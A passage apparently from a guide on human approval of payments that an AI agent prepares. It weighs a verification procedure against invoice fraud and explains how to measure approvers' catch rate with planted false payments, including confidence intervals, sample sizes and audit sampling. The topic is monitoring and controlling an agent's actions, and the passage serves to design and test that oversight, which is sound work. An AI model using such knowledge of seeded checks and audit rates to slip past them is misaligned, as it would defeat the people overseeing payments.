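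Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies greatly in quality. A randomized experiment with students supports the written reason, a small experiment with agent approvals supports the record in step 3, and evidence mostly from breast screening supports the blind second decision. The phone call is probably the most valuable step. It doesn't depend on a psychological theory, because it gives the approver a fact that neither the agent nor the email can change. If the company had to drop something, it should drop the second approver and keep the call.

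The procedure would still fail if an accomplice at the supplier confirmed the false account. It could also miss an error in a real invoice, such as a charge for pumps that never arrived, which only the delivery note would reveal.

If Leila and Omar spend a total of 40 minutes on the payment and their time costs €60 an hour, the check costs €40. It pays for itself if it prevents one €180,000 loss in 4,500 such payments (€180,000 ÷ €40). Checking a €90 invoice the same way would cost almost half the invoice amount, and checking 100 payments a day would take more than eight full-time employees. A company can afford this procedure only if its rules allow lighter checks for most payments.

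### How to tell whether it works

The company could plant false payment requests among the real ones and count how many its approvers refuse. Suppose they catch 10 of 20. The obvious estimate of their catch rate is 50%, but with so few tests the true rate could be very different. A standard way to express this is the exact 95% interval, which contains every true rate that fits the result reasonably well. Its lower end is the rate p at which approvers would catch 10 or more of 20 only 2.5% of the time:

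P(10 or more caught out of 20 | p) = 2.5%, which gives p ≈ 27%

The upper end, found the same way from the chance of catching 10 or fewer, is about 73%. So the company can't tell whether its approvers miss about a quarter of false payments or almost three quarters.

| Seeded errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
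| 100 of 200 | 50% | 43% to 57% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

A checker who catches all 20 planted false payments could still be missing one false payment in six. To halve the width of the confidence interval, a company needs roughly four times as many planted payments.

Comparing two procedures takes more data still. If approvers catch 10 of 20 seeds under the old procedure and 14 of 20 under the new one, the improvement is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse to 50 points better. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50% to 70%, the company would need about

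2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90

seeds under each procedure. At one a day, a single approver would need more than four months for each half of the comparison.

Several approvers can share the work, but their results don't simply add up. If some people are careful and others aren't, ten seeds shown to one person reveal less than one seed shown to each of ten people. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of seeds by

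1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of seeds per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. With ten approvers, ten seeds each and an r of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 100 seeds are worth only about 36 independent ones. It is better to spread a few seeds over many approvers, though the company then learns about the procedure and hardly anything about each individual.

The choice of seeds matters as much as their number. An obvious fake, such as a payment to "Test Supplier Ltd", tests only whether approvers are paying attention at all. Seeds should include harder cases, such as a changed account number on a genuine invoice, and the company should report the results for each kind separately. Some seeds should come from mistakes the agent has made, because approvers who catch invented errors may still miss the ones the agent tends to make.

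The company also has to count refusals of legitimate payments, but it doesn't need seeds for this, since real legitimate requests are plentiful. It can follow up the refusals and check how many of those payments were legitimate.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of the approvals. Such an audit will seldom find a wrong payment. If one approved request in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 300 will have no bad requests about three times out of four (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). The audit can show much sooner whether approvers did their checks, because the auditor can see in every sampled case whether the approver noted the expected account before seeing the request and called the number in the contract.
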